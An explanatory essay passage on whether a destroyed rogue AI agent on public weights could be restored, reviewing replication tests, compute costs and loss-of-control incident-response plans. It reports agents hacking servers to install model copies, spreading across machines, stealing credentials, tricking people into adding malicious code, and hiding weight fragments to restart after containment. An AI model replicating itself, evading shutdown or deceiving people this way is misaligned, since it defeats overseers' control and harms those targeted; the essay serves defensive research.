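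The table's minimum of three servers has only 24 processors. The recommendation probably allows for many users at once, whereas a stranger running one agent could accept slow replies. The stranger could also rent the processors. If each rented for $1 an hour, 24 would cost $576 a day, and the 16 in the one-trillion-parameter example would cost $384.

Buying the model's output from Moonshot AI is much cheaper. 快刀青衣 gives a price of $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so $576 would buy about 38 million tokens. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second all day would produce 4.3 million, which would cost about $65 plus the charge for the text it read. But Moonshot AI can close the customer's account, a risk that a stranger with their own copy and hardware doesn't face.

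Using a smaller model also saves money. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge in using open models, more than named any other challenge. Hardware is therefore a much bigger obstacle for someone who needs the imagined agent's exact model than for someone who can choose another.

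### How well agents can get machines and money

In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Researchers have since tested many of the skills an agent would need for this. Their results roughly indicate how quickly a new agent could regain what a destroyed one had lost.

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto the new machines and keeping access to them. On 11 of these groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of getting money and buying computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and stay there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*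 shows a similar pattern for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other stages.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of ten succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which exceeds 50% once $p$ is about 7%. Such a low rate may not be a problem for an agent that can retry freely, but it would be for one that loses its account after the first mistake.

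The tests also make the stranger's job look harder than it is. Someone who has the weights has already finished the first stage, and can install the model on a machine and keep it running by ordinary means. The agent would need the later skills mainly if it had to do this without help.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several of the stages together by telling agents to break into a prepared server and install a working copy of a model and its harness. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 19% of runs, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude and GPT agents installed copies of Qwen because their own weights stay on their companies' computers.

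Some models have a much higher success rate when refusals are excluded. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. The rate that excludes refusals is probably the better guide for someone who has removed a model's safeguards.

In a further run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more machines, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention after the start. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. But the researchers had chosen targets that each had a single, fairly easy weakness, no defenses and a processor large enough for the model. An ordinary hacked web server probably wouldn't have such a processor. The copies shared a goal because the researchers had supplied it and each copy passed the original instructions to the next, not because they ran on the same weights.

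Some agents, most often those running on Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. For an agent on a public model, the weights may therefore be the easiest part to replace.

Reviewers disagree about how much such tests prove. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) calls the evidence on replication speculative and finds that the two studies it assessed conflict. It also sees a substantial gap between doing separate tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. However, both studies date from 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's test agents combined several of the skills when they broke into real systems, stole credentials and took computing resources for themselves, though they still relied on OpenAI to run their model. None of the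 replication tests showed an agent covering its own costs for months.

Successful replication may also leave out part of what the agent had. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as the model's weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in. The definition does not mention memory, accounts or money, so a replica could meet it and still be only a re-creation of the imagined agent.

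### Replacing each thing the old agent lost

Suppose somebody shuts down the imagined agent, cancels its accounts and deletes its files, and a stranger then downloads its model. The stranger can replace some of what was lost but cannot recover the originals from the weights.

| What the agent lost | Can the weights recover it? | What could replace it? | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
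| Email and other accounts | No | New accounts, without the old history | Yes, where opening an account is difficult |
| Seized or frozen money | No | New income, or a person who pays | Yes, by earning more |
| A wallet key with no copies left | No | A new wallet, but not the old balance | No, barring a flaw in how the key was made or in the cryptography |
| A wallet key that somebody copied | No | The copy | No, since anyone with the copy can use it |
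| Private contacts | No | New contacts, or old ones who come forward | Yes, in finding people and winning their trust |
| Host computers | No, but any suitable machine will do | Rented, borrowed or stolen computers | Yes |

A person can open an email account in minutes without help from a model. Banks and some other services check a customer's identity first, and RepliBench includes simplified versions of these checks. Better models will probably pass more of them, though the services can make them stricter. A new account would also lack the reputation of the agent's old one.

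Lost money is harder to replace if the agent has to earn it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the prospect of agents that earn enough to buy their own computing, so that no single user could shut them down by stopping payment. People have already tried OpenClaw agents on trading and freelance work. The UK AI Security Institute found that new public tools for connecting AI systems to financial services increasingly let those systems carry out transactions as well as read data.

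If processors rented for two dollars an hour each, an agent running on sixteen of them would have to earn $768 a day to cover the rent, before any other expense. A model that fits on one processor would need only $48 a day, but would probably be worse at earning money. If a sympathizer paid the bill, the agent would not have to earn the rent, but it would depend on that person.

The wallet is the clearest case where a more capable model may make no difference. If every copy of the key is gone, the model would need to find a weakness in the wallet's cryptography or in how the software generated the key. An accomplice who kept a copy of the key can spend the money without any AI.

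Contacts are different because other people have records of them. The supplier who wrote to the imagined agent probably still has the emails, and the few dozen others who exchanged messages with it probably still have theirs. The new agent could reconstruct part of the old agent's history if some of these people wrote to it or published what they knew. A better model could infer more from such fragments.

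The new agent could also look for different people to help it. In August 2026, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had targeted real people and organizations in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, said the models tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. Neither model's weights are public, but open models have been catching up with closed ones within months. A new agent might therefore find helpers fairly soon, even if none of the old agent's correspondents trusted it.

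The host is the easiest thing to replace, because the stranger can rent another server or may already own a suitable machine. Agents also need less hardware as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in Palisade's test, although it has less than a quarter as many parameters and ran on one processor instead of two.

### Wanting that agent or any capable agent

A stranger who only wants a capable agent has little reason to care about most of these losses. They can use new accounts, new contacts and any machine, and they don't need the old agent's weights either. If a better model is available for download, they will probably use that instead. Many ordinary users have already moved to open models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights.

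Leaked weights are most useful to a stranger when they come from a model well ahead of anything public. That advantage would shrink as open models caught up, which would take roughly three months by Raschka's measure and perhaps longer by private tests. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning that AI has a dangerous ability and malicious people being able to use it readily. Defenders can use that time to prepare. A leak removes most of that time, even if no agent has ever run on the leaked model.

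Someone who wants the old agent back won't necessarily find a newer model better, and the age of the old checkpoint doesn't matter to them. They also want the agent's files and access, so deleting the files and canceling the credentials hinders them far more than it hinders someone who would accept any capable agent. Securing the weights, where that is still possible, would stop someone who would accept any capable agent only if no other model served as well.

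## How emergency plans treat surviving copies

After shutting down a rogue agent, responders have to decide when the incident is over, even if strangers can still download its weights. Most published plans for a loss of control are meant for catastrophes in which an AI has spread to many computers and nobody can stop it. The imagined agent is a much smaller problem, but responders still have to decide what must be gone before they can declare the incident over.

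### Containment and neutralization

The plans broadly follow the sequence of steps that security teams use for ordinary computer break-ins. In 2012 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology set out a standard version: prepare, detect and analyze the intrusion, contain it, eradicate it, recover, and review what happened. If malware infects a hospital's computers, for example, staff disconnect the infected machines, remove the malware and any accounts the intruder created, and restore data from clean backups. The hospital can close the incident even though the criminals still have their malware, because eradication covers only the hospital's own systems.

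*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts this order to an AI that nobody controls. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centers, networks and electricity. This step can succeed even if the AI survives, provided it can no longer act freely. Threat neutralization must come before responders relax containment, because a surviving AI could otherwise start again.

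In Gruetzemacher's example of how an AI might survive, the AI splits up its weights before containment and hides the pieces on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news. When authorities appear to be lifting their restrictions, the program restarts the AI, though the AI might run extremely slowly. Gruetzemacher doesn't discuss models whose weights anyone can download. An agent running on one of these would need to hide only its notes and keys, which a search for pieces of a huge file would miss.

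The framework has no test for when neutralization is complete. Its surest methods are to leave containment in place indefinitely or to replace the affected networks and computers. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give nearly complete confidence that the AI had been neutralized, but doubts that anyone would attempt it unless the damage had been close to existential. Recovery can begin while the AI is contained but not neutralized, though it will be harder.

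Small incidents end more simply. In another of Gruetzemacher's examples, an agent in a data center spreads malware. Somebody detects it and shuts down the instance, and the developer either stops evaluating the model or moves the evaluations to a more secure environment. The weights survive, but the developer decides what happens to them, which no single party could do if the weights were public.

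### Where the RAND and Apollo plans mention weights

RAND, an American research organization, published several papers on loss of control in 2025. In one of them, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. The options are nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools. Vermeer doubts that any of them would be reliable. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organize its eradication without the internet.

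Vermeer never mentions weights. He comes closest when discussing the nuclear option, where he warns that an AI might restore its capability from backed-up systems. One proposed tool, a hypothetical "hunter/killer" AI, would remove the rogue AI from every system it had infected. If the rogue agent ran on a public model, this tool would have to distinguish the agent's copy from identical copies that other people were using lawfully. Comparing the weights wouldn't help, so the tool would have to rely on the agent's notes, accounts and behavior.

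In the summary of *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments improve the security of model weights. They warn that people can modify open-source models with little oversight, which makes a loss of control harder to detect, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources first. The summary doesn't cover what to do about weights that somebody has already copied.

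*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised the U.S. president during a massive cyberattack, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The players wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems. Such a plan would not reach a copy on an accomplice's own computer, because that computer would not have been compromised.

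Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, defines an AI system more broadly. In its loss-of-control playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) count certain prompts and the databases a system consults as parts of the system, along with its weights. The imagined agent's persona file and memory would presumably qualify. But their main recommendations concern where people deploy a system, what it can access and what they authorize it to do. They rate incidents partly by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. By that measure, an agent with widely available weights but no working accounts might rate quite low.

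### Why a leaked model cannot be decommissioned

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalog of risks for people who write safety standards, claims that nobody can decommission a released or leaked model. Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues list this as a separate risk. They note that a developer who limits release to its own servers can easily update or decommission every instance.

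*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states that once someone downloads a copy of a model, the developer can no longer monitor how people use that copy, revoke their access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Whoever has the copy can build it into a new agent without the developer's knowledge.

These points are about models. Gipiškis and colleagues themselves distinguish a model from a system, which contains at least one model as a component, and they make their claim only about the model. The distinction matters because a model survives as long as one copy does, while restoring an agent also requires its state and its access. Let $W$, $S$ and $A$ be the events that somebody trying to restore the agent has its weights, its state and working access. Then

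$$P(W\cap S\cap A)\le\min\{P(W),P(S),P(A)\}.$$

Publishing the weights brings $P(W)$ close to 1, but the chance of a restoration still can't exceed either the chance that the state survived or the chance that some of the access did. If the accomplice is willing to use a different model, as Enoch's developers did, the chance of a restoration no longer depends on the old weights.

The claim also applies to the skills and habits in an agent's weights, but a leak alone isn't enough to determine whether that particular agent can be restored.

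### Proving that no copy got away

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said that the main model involved had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted", according to Quartz (2026). That statement describes the copies OpenAI had. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* called for OpenAI to demonstrate that the AI had not copied itself to somebody else's computer, and for the same demonstration after every escape. Its author conceded that such a copy didn't seem very likely, but argued that other safety-critical industries have to show failure rates like one in a million.

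That standard is hard to meet because a search that finds nothing is only as convincing as its chance of finding something. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that a copy left, and that investigators would find 90% of such copies. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.02\times0.1}{0.02\times0.1+0.98}\approx0.2\%,$$

or about one in 500. To get it down to one in a million, their search could miss no more than about one copy in 20,000. It would be very difficult to show that any search was that thorough, as the hunt for agents' notes on public websites suggests.

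OpenAI also said it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large as the break-in at Hugging Face. That finding depends on what its records captured and doesn't rule out smaller incidents. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its public models, according to The Record. It examined more than 17,000 recorded attack events, though other actions may have gone unrecorded. It used an open-weight model on its own computers for this analysis after the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked it.

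Complete network records would be strong evidence of whether the agents copied the weights out, because the files are so large. If the model was the size of Kimi K3, moving its 1.56 terabytes out over six days would have taken an average of 24 megabits per second. A transfer of that size should appear in the records even if the agents had split it among several routes. Storage logs could also show whether any account under the agents' control had opened the weight files. Only OpenAI has these records, so the blog post calls for the company to provide evidence that would convince independent experts. OpenAI has since said that it is tightening access to model weights and further isolating its test environments, which should make it easier to show in a future incident that agents never reached the files.

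A stolen copy could go unnoticed in storage, where it uses none of the fast memory a large model needs to run, or on processors the thief rents. A commenter on the post argues that anyone with more than 100 gigabytes of that memory would notice a stolen copy using all of it, which may be true of a copy running on a hacked machine. The agents had also got into accounts at four outside services. A source told Reuters that one was Modal, which rents out computing power, so its usage records would be worth checking too.

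None of this helps much with an agent's notes or keys, which are small enough to pass unnoticed in ordinary network traffic. Even with good records, investigators have almost no chance of showing that a key stayed where it was, though they have a fair chance of showing this for a terabyte of data.

### Removing the imagined agent

Anyone can download the imagined agent's weights, so responders have no reason to ask whether the weights got out. They can work through the other parts one at a time. Gruetzemacher would put this incident in the lowest of three classes, in which nobody has to restrict critical infrastructure.

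| Part | Who can remove it | What would show that it is gone | What to watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance and server | The hosting company | The company's records show that the server is off and the disk wiped | Messages or posts in the agent's name |
| Weights | Nobody can remove every copy | Nothing | New agents on the same model, though most will have no connection with the old one |
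| Harness | Nobody, if it is public; the hosting company can delete tools the agent wrote | A wiped disk, but only for those tools | The same tools on another machine |
| Persona file and memory | Whoever controls the server or a backup | Wiped disks and a backup log with no unexplained downloads, which is never complete proof | Messages that contain things only the old agent knew |
| Credentials | The email provider and other issuers | The services reject the old tokens | Attempts to use the canceled tokens |
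| Funds | Anyone with the wallet's key can move them | A zero balance on the public ledger | New payments into or out of the wallet |

The order of these steps matters, for the reason Gruetzemacher gives. If the hosting company has only suspended the server, switching it back on before wiping the disk could restart the agent with its memory and tokens.

The credentials provide the best proof. Once the email provider cancels a token, every copy of it is useless, including copies nobody has found. As with replacing a whole network, responders don't need to know where the copies are, but canceling a token costs almost nothing.

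Responders can also watch for attempts to use a canceled token. An attempt means that at least one copy of the agent's credentials has survived, and whoever made it may also have the agent's memory. The wallet's key still works after responders have moved the money. If a correspondent who hasn't heard about the shutdown sends a late payment, anyone with a copy of the key could spend it. Responders should therefore warn the agent's correspondents as well as watch the ledger.

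Monitoring has no obvious end date, since a backup on a memory stick can last for years. But a backup becomes less useful to an accomplice as the agent's contacts move on and its unfinished tasks lapse, so responders can reasonably check less often over time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that most losses of control will emerge gradually, which would give people time to react. A restored agent might move faster because it would already have its plans and contacts.

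### Removing one agent and preventing others

After these checks, responders could fairly report that they had removed this agent, as far as anyone could tell, but they couldn't rule out a similar one appearing later. Anyone who has the same model, or another of similar ability, could create one with a similar persona file. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a forum post, argues that nobody has a workable strategy for preventing loss of control in systems that people build on open models outside the leading labs.

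Stix and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, and they plan for this danger to last. They define preparedness as keeping the situation in "perennial suspension", which would take lasting limits on what AI systems can do, close monitoring, and emergency plans that people can easily carry out. These measures would apply to the next agent whether or not it had any connection with the last one.

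If responders wait until no similar agent can appear, they will never close the incident, and the companies involved will have to keep their emergency measures in place indefinitely. But responders may leave the weakness the agent exploited unrepaired if they assume that removing that agent has ended the danger. A stranger's new agent could then exploit the same weakness with no information about the old one.
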